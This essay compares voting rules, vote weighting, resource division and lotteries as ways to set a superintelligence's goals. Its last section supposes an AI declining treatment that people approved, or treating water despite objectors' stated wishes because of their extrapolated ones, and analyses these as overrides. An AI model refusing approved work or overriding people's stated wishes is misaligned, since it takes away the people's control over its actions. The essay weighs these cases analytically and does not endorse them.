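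Taking the weights from the voters can remove the protection that the veto was meant to provide, although it looks fairer. In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues generate one statement from each simulated voter's perspective and weight them all equally. If 51 per cent of people propose the same cruel plan, it gets 51 per cent of the weight. To block it, the other 49 per cent would have to prefer options with more than 51 per cent of the weight, but all the other options together have only 49 per cent. The 51 per cent can block every alternative. Kizilkaya and Kempe weight options by how many voters rank them among their top k choices. In the example of 100 people, A wins if k is one and B wins if k is two.

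Weights based on the options themselves can still depend on how somebody describes those options. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to AI policies, which specify how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. It treats each policy as a point in a geometric space and measures a set of policies by its volume. This works for a small, fixed list of situations and actions, but there is no standard list of everything a superintelligence could do, and a different list changes the volumes. If a machine can only build or wait, half of all policies by volume have it build more than half the time. If the designers list building by day and building by night as separate actions, three quarters do.

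If the superintelligence can always write a plan that everyone likes slightly better, all of humanity together can block every plan. Chooi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small amount of slack, ε, to the right-hand side of the blocking condition. They also show that a system could then find a surviving option without consulting everyone. It draws a random sample of options and asks one randomly chosen person after another to strike out their least favourite, until one is left. For a slack of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, the sample must contain about 1.6 million options by their formula, however many voters there are. But with that much slack, a group needs more than 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, to block anything.

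Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting each option by the total utility that people get from it. An option is then the only survivor if more than half of the voters rank it first and it has more than half of the total utility. Unlike Moulin's original rule, this weighting requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Chooi and colleagues do this by giving everyone the same total utility to spread across the options, so a person who cares enormously about the outcome counts no more than one who barely cares.

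## The case for weighting votes by intensity or stake

Majority rule, unanimity and Moulin's proportional veto all ignore how much people care. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, give the example of a town voting on a park that 10,000 people value at $100 each and 11,000 people would pay $2 each to avoid. Majority rule rejects the park, although its supporters would gain $1 million and its opponents would lose only $22,000.

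The Spartan assembly voted by shouting, which was a crude way to weight votes by intensity. Judges shut in a nearby house decided which shout was louder. A few people who cared could drown out a larger number who didn't, but people could also shout loudly for things they barely wanted.

In the example of 100 people, suppose each person gets votes equal to the difference between what A and B are worth to them. Sixty people prefer A by 1 each, so A gets 60 votes. Thirty-nine prefer B by 6 each and one prefers it by 4, so B wins with 238. Weighting would also stop Cederborg's mildly cruel 51 per cent, who would cast 5.1 votes against their victims' 49,000.

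### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is an effect on someone's interests, so feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to create one. On this view, equal votes are fair when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. If a decision affects only one person, that person should have all the power over it, so the right to control your own body and the right to vote come from the same principle. The principle also implies that anyone with a stake should have a vote.

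Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar view, arguing that people should be able to shape their own lives. In an example adapted from theirs, Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on three projects. Each project would benefit a different person by 10 units and harm the other two by 1 unit each. With equal votes, every project fails by two to one. With votes proportional to stakes, every project passes by 10 to 2, and each person gains 8 units overall.

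Weighting also removes voting cycles. Ana, Ben and Cleo's majority votes formed a cycle when they chose between work on ageing, energy and space travel. Suppose they value the options as follows.

| | Ageing | Energy | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 |

Space beats ageing by two votes to one when everyone's vote counts equally, but loses by 10 to 2 when votes are weighted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that cycles can't occur if the weights are recalculated for each pair of options, because each vote then compares two totals.

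The weights can also favour people who are badly off. If they are proportional to the change in the square root of each person's welfare, someone who would fall from 100 to 81 has the same weight as someone who would fall from 4 to 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of justice to determine how much priority the worst-off get. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that this scheme settles their disagreement before anyone votes. That is a serious problem for a superintelligence, because whoever programs its measure of stakes would settle the disagreement for everyone. They also object that the scheme could give a disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects more power than someone whose life plans depend on it. This objection is weaker, because the formula gives little weight to anyone with little to gain or lose, unless the priority for the worst-off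 is extreme.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also allows a few strong wishes to outweigh many weak ones. Arbital's outline says that an animal-rights activist therefore shouldn't need to seize control of the project to protect animals. If people believed this, they would have less reason to fight over who builds the machine.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are known, because officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which side that person is on. A superintelligence that could read people's wishes would know both, so weighted voting would amount to adding up everyone's welfare. Tiny gains for many people can then outweigh a terrible loss for one. If a life is valued at $10 million, a gain of one cent for each of eight billion people outweighs seven deaths. Weighting protects a minority only if the minority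 stands to lose more in total than the majority stands to gain, so it wouldn't protect Dave the knuckle-cracker.

### Making people pay for extra votes

If a system simply asks people how much they care, they have a reason to exaggerate. The sixty could win by claiming A is worth 4 units more to them than B, instead of 1. They would then have 240 votes to B's 238, until the other side started exaggerating too.

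Selling votes at a flat price doesn't solve this. In Posner and Weyl's example, Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and Con would lose $50. Each vote costs $1 and raises the buyer's chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro but only 50 cents to Con, who buys none. A hundred people like Con would lose $5,000 in total, but none of them would buy a vote, so one Pro would still win.

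Under quadratic voting, v votes cost v². One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. For someone who already has v votes, the price of a little more voting power is about 2v per vote. If winning is worth u to them and each vote has a chance p of changing the result, an extra vote is worth pu. They stop buying when

2v = pu, or v = pu/2.

Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, the side with more at stake wins.

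Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price always has this effect. If v votes cost v³, the number of votes people buy would rise only with the square root of how much they care, so ten people with 9 units each at stake would lose to forty people with 1 unit each. If v votes cost v to the power of 1.5, the number would rise with the square of how much they care, and one person with 6 units at stake would beat twenty people with 1 unit each. As the exponent falls toward 1, the person who cares most gets their way, and as it grows, everyone buys about one vote and the result is majority rule.

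In Posner and Weyl's version, voters share the money equally afterwards. Suppose everyone in the example of 100 people buys one vote for each unit of difference between A and B. The sixty pay 1 each, the thirty-nine pay 36 each and the remaining person pays 16, for a total of 1,480. Everyone gets 14.80 back. The sixty lose the vote, but each comes out 13.80 ahead in money, which partly compensates them.

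This becomes less convincing with eight billion voters, because each person's chance of changing the result is tiny. If that chance is one in a billion per vote and winning is worth $10,000 to you, it makes sense to buy only five millionths of a vote. Someone who spends a dollar just to make a point then has as much influence as 200,000 people who did the calculation.

Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, don't require money. Everyone gets a stock of votes for a series of decisions and can save them for the ones they care about most. With three votes each, Ana, Ben and Cleo could each put all three on their own project, and every project would pass by 3 to 0. Lalley and Weyl class this as charging a flat price per vote, which they say leads to rule by whoever cares most. That seems too harsh, because nobody can cast more votes than they have saved. A better criticism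 is that the votes reveal little about how much people care. Someone who cares slightly more about one issue than the others might put all their votes on it, just like someone who cares about nothing else.

### Colorado and other trials

Democrats in Colorado's legislature used quadratic voting to decide which bills should share a small pot of money. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), their previous method had left them with a "big blob" of bills with similar numbers of votes. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* says the House Democrats first tried the new method in 2019, after weeks of inconclusive discussion. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting and helped run the trial.

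Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) explains that each lawmaker got 100 credits, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. But a Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024. Colorado Politics' *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (2024) reports that House Democrats then used a different process to set priorities for about $22 million. RadicalxChange's page *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* draws a lesson about transparency in public bodies. The experiment suggests that politicians can use quadratic ballots, but it doesn't show that the winning bills did more good than others would have.

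Laboratory results are somewhat more informative. Lalley and Weyl say that people's votes in experiments were roughly proportional to how much they cared, and that the outcomes were much closer to the best possible than under majority rule. Weyl co-founded a company to sell quadratic voting, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. One such test, *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), simulated votes on rewarding projects for past work. Across 10,000 runs, quadratic voting resisted manipulation better than taking the mean or the median of people's votes, though the simulated voters behaved as programmed and real people may vote differently.

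The theory assumes that an extra credit is worth the same to a voter however many they have, which may not be true of real voters. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets* (2025) cites one laboratory experiment that gives this assumption some support and another study that casts doubt on it because people dislike risk.

Charging for votes may also discourage people from voting. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, describes an online experiment in which groups voted over 25 rounds. Participants received 10 units each round, and a vote cost 0, 1 or 3 units, depending on the group. Those charged received enough credit at the start to cover every vote. The fee was flat, so the experiment is evidence about charging in general rather than about quadratic prices.

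Posner and Weyl also estimate what quadratic voting would have done to Proposition 8, the 2008 ban on same-sex marriage that Californians passed by 52 per cent to 48. They value the loss to gay and lesbian Californians at $57 billion. For the ban to do more good than harm, each of about three million surplus supporters would have to value it at $18,750, nearly a third of the median household income. The calculation mistakenly multiplies the share of *households* headed by same-sex couples by the number of *people* in California. With about three people per household, the correct figure is roughly $13,000 per supporter. That still seems far more than most supporters would have paid, so their conclusion probably holds. But they concede that the ban could have passed if the minority had been smaller or poorer.

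### Whose units?

The most obvious objection is that if votes cost money, rich people can buy more of them, even when they care no more than anyone else. Posner and Weyl reply that the rich couldn't use this advantage simply to take money from the poor. Suppose a law would take $1 from each of the poorest fifty people in a town of 100 and give the $50 to the richest. The richest person would buy at most seven votes, for $49. The poorest fifty could each buy half a vote for 25 cents, giving them 25 votes in total.

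That works because a dollar is worth the same to both sides, but it doesn't work for parks or marriage laws. If a change would make two people equally happy, but one would pay $10,000 for it and the other $100, the richer person buys 100 times as many votes. The philosopher Alfred Archer and co-authors argue that markets in votes can't deliver their supposed benefits without a tyranny of wealth.

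Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth because a person's votes equal the square root of the coins they spend. Someone who spends 10,000 coins gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) argues that, under certain conditions, a form of quadratic voting treats voters more equally than giving them one vote per coin. But *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) gives the total as the sum of the square roots of what each person spends. If the rich voter pays 10,000 people to spend one coin each, the coins buy 10,000 votes again.

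Designers can avoid the problem of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes. *Impartiality and Democracy* notes that such schemes differ considerably from selling votes for money. Lalley and Weyl's model uses credits, but it assumes many decisions, none of them very important. If one decision matters far more than the rest, everyone spends all their credits on it, and quadratic voting becomes majority rule. In the example, with 100 credits each, everyone casts ten votes, and A beats B by 600 to 400. The choice of a superintelligence's goals could easily matter that much more than any other decision.

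Equal credits also limit the influence of someone with a lot at stake in many decisions. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca think this is fair, because everyone should have the same total power. Angell and Huseby disagree, because they think a person whose life depends on more decisions needs more votes to control their own life.

To give more votes to people who care more or have more at stake, the system has to compare one person's gains with another's. Arbital's outline suggests using brain activity to measure which pizza topping someone with contradictory tastes would enjoy most. That measurement wouldn't settle how to compare two people, because somebody would still have to decide how much activity in Ana's brain counts for as much as a given amount in Ben's.

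One alternative is to rescale everyone's utilities to a common standard. A system could give everyone the same range, so that the gap between each person's best and worst options is always 1, or the same variance, which measures how far a person's utilities spread around their average. The choice of standard matters a great deal in the example of 100 people.

| How the system sets the units | Votes for A | Votes for B |
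|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 60 | 238 |
| Equal variance | 81 | 99 |
| Equal range | 30 | 40 |
| Equal range, with option D on the list | 30 | 3 |
| Equal credits, all spent on this choice | 600 | 400 |

Option D would make each of the thirty-nine 100 units worse off and leave everyone else at the baseline. Nobody wants D, but adding it to the list widens the gap between the thirty-nine's best and worst options so much that the difference between A and B looks trivial. A superintelligence could do dreadful things to anyone, so its list would contain many options like D. Equalising ranges would then give the least say on ordinary questions to the people who could suffer most.

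Cederborg describes a stranger problem with equal variance in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. His example also features someone called Bob, but this Bob gives the maximum utility to one option and the minimum to every other. If there are N options and these utilities are 1 and 0, the variance is about 1/N, so raising it to 1 means multiplying Bob's utilities by about √N. Most people would find many possible futures nearly ideal and many others nearly as bad as possible. If half the options are worth 1 to someone and half are worth 0, the variance is 1/4, and the system only doubles that person's utilities.

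| Number of options | How far Bob's favourite leads the rest | Ordinary people he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 50 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | about 500,000 |
| 10²¹ | about 32 billion | about 16 billion |

With 10²¹ options, Bob gets his favourite outcome even if everyone else on Earth thinks it is the worst possible one. A superintelligence could realistically have that many options. Cederborg imagines it choosing a successor in which each person's delegate has anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ possible successors.

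Perhaps nobody is quite like Bob, but people who are merely very hard to please gain influence too. Someone who would be happy with only one option in a million has about as much influence as 500 ordinary people.

Cederborg points out that the method is much safer when one person uses it to decide between moral theories. That person is considering far fewer actions, and it would be surprising if one of their theories called for hurting another. But some people want to hurt others, and equal variance would give them as much weight as anyone else, or more if they were as single-minded as Bob.

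### If the machine can read minds

A superintelligence that read everyone's preferences accurately would make lying pointless and wouldn't need to charge for votes. But it would still give more weight to people who actually cared more. The sixty could get their way if they came to care four times as much about the choice between A and B, perhaps by spending years among people who talked about little else. Under equal variance, becoming impossible to please would work better for them.

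Weighting votes by intensity also works against people who have learned to expect little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise the case of women who support decisions that keep them subordinate. Weighting by intensity would give these women less say because mistreatment had taught them to want less.

Weighing people's interests instead of their wishes would help stop them from gaining votes by cultivating a passion, but it requires a theory of what is good for people, which they may reject. Extrapolating what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer might also help, provided they would then lose the cultivated passion. It would probably do less about passions they hold sincerely. Designers could also have the machine read everyone's preferences before announcing the rule, so that nobody could change them in time, but this wouldn't work for people born later. Parents who knew the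 rule could raise their children to care intensely and sincerely about whatever the parents wanted.

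## The case for dividing resources or drawing lots instead of deciding together

Majority rule, unanimity, vetoes and weighted votes all pick one outcome for everybody. If the superintelligence could instead confine each option to the people who chose it, nobody would need to vote. In the example of 100 people, sixty could have A, thirty-nine could have B and one could have C. If the options were still worth as much to them, their gains would total 159.5, compared with 98 for the best single outcome.

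People already settle most questions by dividing resources and letting each person decide what to do with their share. Households choose their own dinners, for example, so towns don't need to vote on them. A superintelligence could go much further by giving people separate land, computers or even planets. Humanity would then need a common answer only to the questions that division couldn't settle, and it could settle some of those by drawing lots.

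### Many communities, or one universe each

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lists dozens of very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and doesn't believe that one society could be best for all of them. He wants a framework of many communities that people join voluntarily and that can't impose their ideals on outsiders.

He illustrates it with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. If you take more from the others than you give them, they will leave without you. If they give you less than your presence is worth to them, people in another world will offer you more. So in a stable world, everyone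 receives what they contribute, unless all the members accept some other principle, such as equal division.

Nozick also argues for many communities on the assumption that one society is best for everyone. Nobody knows what that society looks like, so people have to try different communities and abandon the bad ones. He says people must actually live in these communities because a computer simulation isn't enough. A superintelligence might simulate societies well enough to weaken this argument, but a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain people who suffer in the failed societies.

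Real communities affect each other, and moving between them is expensive, so people who stay in one may simply be unable to afford to leave, as Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*. A superintelligence could pay for the move, but it couldn't satisfy everyone's wishes about how *other* communities live, because those wishes conflict. Cederborg's mildly cruel 51 per cent could run their own community however they liked, but couldn't force the other 49 per cent to join it as victims. Bader defends this restriction by arguing that wishes about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set that can be satisfied for everyone at once. He also grants that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

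Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, takes division to its limit by proposing that each person get a simulated universe that adapts to their own extrapolated wishes. This would avoid the need to combine different people's wishes. People could live there as software, or robots could look after their bodies while they experienced the simulation. A universe could have an undo button, and if one person's AI misunderstood them, the damage would stay inside that universe.

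Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce". Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to go unmet. That seems too strong, because some people want their lives to be real. He suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation, but that wouldn't give a real marriage to someone who wants one.

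*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) proposes a similar scheme of separate utopias based on each person's extrapolated wishes. An AI advocate represents each person, people can pool their resources, and a few baseline rules forbid things like unwanted torture. Roko argues that separation reduces the need for policing because most human conflicts arise between people who live close together.

### What a fair share guarantees

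Fair-division theory is about how to split something among people who value its parts differently. A division among n people is proportional if each thinks their own share is worth at least 1/n of the whole. One way to divide a strip of land proportionally among 100 people is to move a line slowly across it. Each person calls out when they think the land behind the line is worth a hundredth of the whole, and the first caller takes that piece and leaves. Everyone else thinks the piece was worth at most a hundredth, so at least 99 hundredths remain, by their own valuations, for the other 99 people. Repeating the process with the remaining land gives everyone who calls honestly at least a hundredth by their own valuation, even if others lie.

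A proportional division can still leave people envious. Suppose Ana thinks her share is worth 35 per cent of the whole, Ben's 50 per cent and Cleo's 15 per cent. She has more than a third but would rather have Ben's. In an envy-free division, nobody would prefer another person's share. Such a division always exists if people can cut the resource as finely as they like and the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts.

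People often do better than these guarantees because their tastes differ. If Ana values a coast at 70 and a forest at 30, while Ben values them at 40 and 60, she can take the coast and he the forest. They then get 70 and 60, whereas half of each would be worth only 50 to either.

But fair-division theory normally assumes that people care only about their own share, so it doesn't help with Bob, who can't bear heretics going unpunished anywhere.

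Dividing resources leaves open who has a claim and whether the claims should be equal. One commenter on Roko's proposal suggests that an aligned superintelligence could give everyone the same amount of computing power. Equal shares are a natural starting point because nobody has done anything to earn a galaxy's resources. Nozick's market, in which communities compete for members, is no substitute, because once a machine can do all the useful work, many people may have little to contribute except their company.

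Equal shares still require someone to decide who counts as a separate person. Yampolskiy suggests that software snapshots of someone at different ages could each live in their own universe. If every snapshot received a full share, a person with eight billion of them would hold about half of everything. Shares for newborns also have to come from somewhere. If they come from everyone, large families dilute other people's holdings, and if they come only from the parents, children in large families start out poor. Restricting births avoids both results but stops some people from having the families they want. A discussion of the fictional utopia *everything is okay* accepts that its ruler does this to people if no substitute will satisfy them.

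### When pooling beats splitting

An even split can also waste resources. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe hybrid goods, which satisfy different views with the same resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Dividing a galaxy equally would give each group half of what it could have had, but filling the galaxy with people who are both blissful and wise might give each group nearly everything it wanted.

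People can also gain by trading shares. For example, most people might want a comfortable, recognisably human civilisation, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would come close to their ideal. Groups may also trade because they value different places, or because some care more about the near future or are more willing to take risks.

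People with similar views sometimes have less to trade with each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, since no single act of worship honours both gods.

Trade helps least when views are linear in resources, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. (For most personal comforts, extra wealth matters less and less.) Suppose two groups with linear views each have one ideal way to use a galaxy, and neither values the other's. If they hold equal shares, each can achieve half of its maximum alone. A hybrid use is better for both only if it achieves more than half of the maximum on each view. If the best hybrid achieves only 40 per cent, both do better by keeping their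 galaxies separate. They also have little reason to swap galaxies, because each group would lose as much value as it gained.

The initial shares largely determine how much people with linear views achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were such an altruist, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people competing for distant galaxies. Even if all the altruists agreed, equal shares would leave about 99 per cent of the competitors' resources for other purposes.

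### What nobody can divide

Separate universes would still run on machines in the same physical world, and somebody would have to guard those machines. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme wishes might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world they run on. He thinks the physical world would be easier to secure once most people had left it. But whoever controlled it would have power over everyone who had left, so the rule for controlling it would matter more than before.

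Physical shares don't contain every risk either. If each of eight billion owners ran one experiment with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everybody's share, at least one experiment would almost certainly do so. Humanity would need a common limit on such experiments.

The Earth is hard to divide for a similar reason. People can split up the land, but they share a climate. The commenter who suggested equal computing power thinks nobody would want a physical utopia once virtual ones were available, because no one wants to be constrained by the laws of physics. Roko replies only "Maybe", which seems right, because some people may not accept a virtual copy of a place that matters to them, such as the churchyard where their grandparents are buried and where they want to be buried too.

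Relationships can't always be divided fairly because they require both people. If Ana wants to live with Ben and Ben wants to live alone, no division of resources satisfies both. A superintelligence could create another Ben who loves Ana, but he would be either a new person made to order or, if he isn't conscious, a puppet. Nozick thought people would rather live among equals than be the "queen bee" in a world of inferiors, a preference that may limit the demand for such companions but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

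The most serious problem is what people might do to the beings inside their own shares. In the comments on Roko's proposal, Cederborg gives the example of Bob the punisher and Steve the heretic. The rules forbid torture and require every created mind to consent enthusiastically to its creation. So Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. This breaks no rules, because nobody tortures OldSteve and he consents to being created. But it hurts Steve, who regards OldSteve as himself.

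Roko suggested letting people block an activity in somebody else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would destroy both amounts, which would discourage frivolous objections. Cederborg answered that people with modest needs could use this to attack others. If everyone had an equal share, ten people could destroy nine victims' shares by giving up nine of their own, and live comfortably on the tenth. A bloc with 55 per cent of all resources could give up 45 to destroy everyone else's 45, and keep 10. Roko thought such a bloc would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM in the first place. Cederborg replied that people today aren't coordinated in the way their AI advocates would be.

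Roko also proposed a "cosmic block" that would prevent Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. This would require the system to erase Bob's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. Two friends who had nearly stopped speaking because of Steve might then forget the reason. Cederborg argued that a clever AI could still infer that Steve exists from his effects on other people, and that erasing so much would make everyone's wishes harder to extrapolate.

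Even without a malicious advocate, it is unclear which created lives are acceptable. Roko gives the example of a man who fills his volcano lair with devoted companions. They consent and mostly enjoy their lives, but their world revolves around him. Banning their creation would deprive them of lives they would have valued. Roko would look mainly at informed consent and at how much of a being's life is miserable, but admits there is no neat boundary.

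Nozick saw the same difficulty in his thought experiment, because someone could imagine slaves who most wanted to serve. He therefore barred people from creating a world that they know will make its inhabitants want to live there above all other worlds, or want to obey a particular person. This rule covers only what the creator knows, but a superintelligence could predict its creations' wants so well that it could hardly design any contented companion without breaking it.

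People who care about created beings could instead pay the owners of those beings to treat them better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could greatly improve the welfare of digital beings if most owners were indifferent and better treatment were cheap. But the protection would depend on how much people could afford to pay, and some owners would refuse. A scheme of separate utopias therefore needs a common rule about who counts as a victim, even if the scheme leaves nearly everything else to individuals.

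Children also need a way to leave their community. Roko cites the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal for an archipelago of self-governing communities, in which the central government sends someone to teach every child about the other communities and how to leave. Some parents would see that lesson as an attack on their way of life.

### Drawing lots

If a question needs a single answer, such as how warm the Earth should be, the superintelligence could draw one person at random and do what that person likes best, a rule called random dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie, because your answer matters only if the superintelligence draws you, and then you want it to know your real favourite. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is essentially the only rule that never rewards lying and never picks an option that everybody thinks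 is worse than another.

In 2010 the philosopher Ben Saunders defended a form of drawing lots called lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides. It challenges the argument that treating people as equals requires majority rule, because it also counts votes equally. With 100 voters, each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, whoever casts it. May's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. Lottery voting also gives a permanent minority of 40 per cent a 40 per cent chance of winning, whereas under majority rule it never wins.

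In the example of 100 people, each person's expected utility from the lottery is the average of their utilities for A, B and C, weighted by the respective chances of 60, 39 and 1 per cent.

| | Each of 60 people | Each of 39 people | The remaining person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority rule (A) | +2 | −5 | −5 |
| Random dictatorship | +1.595 | −2.605 | −3.385 |

The lottery is better than majority rule for the forty, but it isn't a Pareto improvement on the baseline, because they still expect to lose. If everyone had to consent to the draw beforehand, the forty would refuse.

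They might all accept a different lottery, with a one-in-four chance of B and a three-in-four chance of C. Its expected value is 0.625 for each of 99 people and 0.125 for the last. Everyone expects to gain, although the last person will regret agreeing if B comes up.

Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed using the prospect of a lottery to encourage consensus. In a simple version, each voter names a compromise and a favourite. If everybody names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn voter's favourite wins.

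Suppose 55 people want X and 45 want Y. Each person values their favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise, Z, at 0.8. Majority rule picks X and leaves the 45 with nothing. A lottery that follows one randomly chosen person's preference is worth 0.55 to the larger group and 0.45 to the smaller one, so everyone prefers Z to the lottery. If Z is adopted when everyone names it and the lottery is held otherwise, nobody can gain by refusing when the others all name Z. But one fanatic who values Z at 0 can force the lottery on everybody, and there is probably at least one such person among eight billion.

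This method would fail in the earlier example too. The sixty expect 1.595 from the lottery and only 1 from B, so they would refuse B unless someone compensated them. If people could transfer utility like money, each of the thirty-nine could give up 1 unit, raising each of the sixty to 1.65. Everybody would then prefer the deal to the lottery. But the thirty-nine would be no better off than under the baseline, and the remaining person would still lose 1. The thirty-nine would be compensating the sixty for giving up a chance of imposing A. The random-dictator baseline in bargaining has the same effect.

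### One permanent draw or many small ones

A lottery is much easier to accept if people hold it often. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions and 40 per cent of people are always on the losing side of a majority vote. With a separate draw for each decision, weighted by the size of each group, this minority would almost certainly win between 350 and 450. If a single draw settled all 1,000, they would have a 40 per cent chance of winning every decision and would otherwise win none.

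For people with linear views, the two arrangements have the same average value. An equal division of resources also has that value if projects work just as well on a small scale. Someone who mainly wants a decent life should strongly prefer the division, because a guaranteed small share of a universe could provide one.

Repeating a lottery makes its results more predictable but doesn't improve bad odds. If the forty faced the choice between A, B and C a thousand times, each of the thirty-nine would end up about 2,600 units below the baseline.

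Frequent draws also make it more likely that somebody dangerous wins one. Suppose a million people would end humanity if they could. One draw from eight billion people has a 1 in 8,000 chance of picking one of them, but 10,000 independent draws have a 71 per cent chance of picking at least one. Small lotteries are therefore safer only if the winner can't do much damage.

A lottery over a superintelligence's permanent goals might be held only once, and its winner could do unlimited damage. Designers could first remove the worst options with a proportional veto such as the Disapproval Veto Core, which leaves S, B and C in the example of 100 people. A random dictator choosing among those would pick B 99 times in 100 and C once. The lottery would then be worth an average of 0.995 to each of 99 people, but still −0.985 to the last person, who can't veto B.

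## What counts as overriding humanity under each rule

If a superintelligence releases a cure that 80 per cent of people want and 20 per cent oppose, the opponents may cite unanimity rule to say that it has overridden humanity. If it withholds the cure, the supporters may make the same accusation under majority rule. Whether it has overridden humanity therefore depends on which rule applies.

Here, an AI overrides people if it does something that the rule lets them stop, or refuses to do something that the rule lets them order. If 80 people outvote 20 under majority rule and the AI follows the vote, it has overridden nobody, even though the 20 didn't get their way.

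### Four cases

Each of these invented cases involves 100 people.

- The AI adds a cure to the drinking water. Eighty people want this and 20 don't want to drink it.
- The AI cools the climate. Sixty people want this and 40 don't, including ten farmers who would lose their rain.
- The AI bans a minority's yearly fast, which affects nobody else. Seventy people want the ban and the 30 who fast don't.
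- The AI declines to treat a fatal disease, although only people who asked for the treatment would get it. Ninety-five people want it to offer treatment. The other five think people should solve such problems themselves.

Suppose a limited veto covers only what the AI does to the holder's own body or livelihood, and a majority decides everything else. Under division of resources, the AI follows each owner's instructions about their own share. The table lists the people the AI overrides.

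| What the AI does | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Limited individual veto | Division of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cure to the water | Nobody (80 outvote 20) | The 20 | The 20 | Any of the 20 whose own water it treats |
| Cools the climate | Nobody (60 outvote 40) | The 40 | The ten farmers (60 outvote the other 30) | No answer, because everyone shares one climate |
| Bans the fast | Nobody (70 outvote 30) | The 30 | The 30 | The 30, if it enforces the ban in their communities |
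| Declines to treat the disease | The 95 | Nobody (five block 95) | The 95 | Anyone who asks for treatment and whose share would cover it |

If the AI instead keeps the cure out of the water, it overrides the 80 under majority rule. Under unanimity, it overrides nobody, but the 80 go without the cure because the 20 blocked it.

The choice of rule makes no difference in one situation, when everyone objects to what the AI does. If it turns people into paperclips despite everyone's objection, it has overridden humanity under all four rules. When people disagree, speakers tend to use "humanity" to mean whichever group they think should have decided.

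### When the AI does nothing

The AI overrides the 95 by declining to act only if a successful vote obliges it to act. A vote might only permit it to act, as a patient's consent permits a surgeon to operate but doesn't oblige the surgeon to. An AI that declined would then disappoint the 95 without overriding them. But this is hard to reconcile with deference, under which human wishes determine what the AI does. If the AI may refuse anything that people approve, it has a veto over every project.

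How much a refusal matters also depends on what else people can do. A patient whose surgeon declines to operate can look for another surgeon. If a superintelligence declines to treat a disease but doesn't interfere with anyone's research, people lose only its help. But if it also stops anyone from building a second superintelligence, perhaps for good safety reasons, the 95 lose their best alternative too, and the refusal looks much more like an override.

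Caution doesn't clearly favour inaction either. Doing nothing often keeps people's options open, which Yudkowsky wants when it is unclear what they would choose. But if the disease kills six million people a year, a year's delay ends all choices for those six million, even though the survivors can still choose treatment later.

Under unanimity rule, the AI overrides nobody by letting them die, but this depends on the baseline, as Rae's objection implies. If the AI had already been treating the disease when voting began, it would need everyone's consent to stop, so withholding treatment would override the 95. Someone dying of the disease would presumably see little difference between the two situations.

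### Acting on wishes that people haven't stated

Suppose all 20 opponents of the cure would change their minds if they understood the biology. The AI knows this and treats the water without asking them again. It overrides 20 people under a unanimity rule for stated wishes, but nobody under a unanimity rule for extrapolated wishes.

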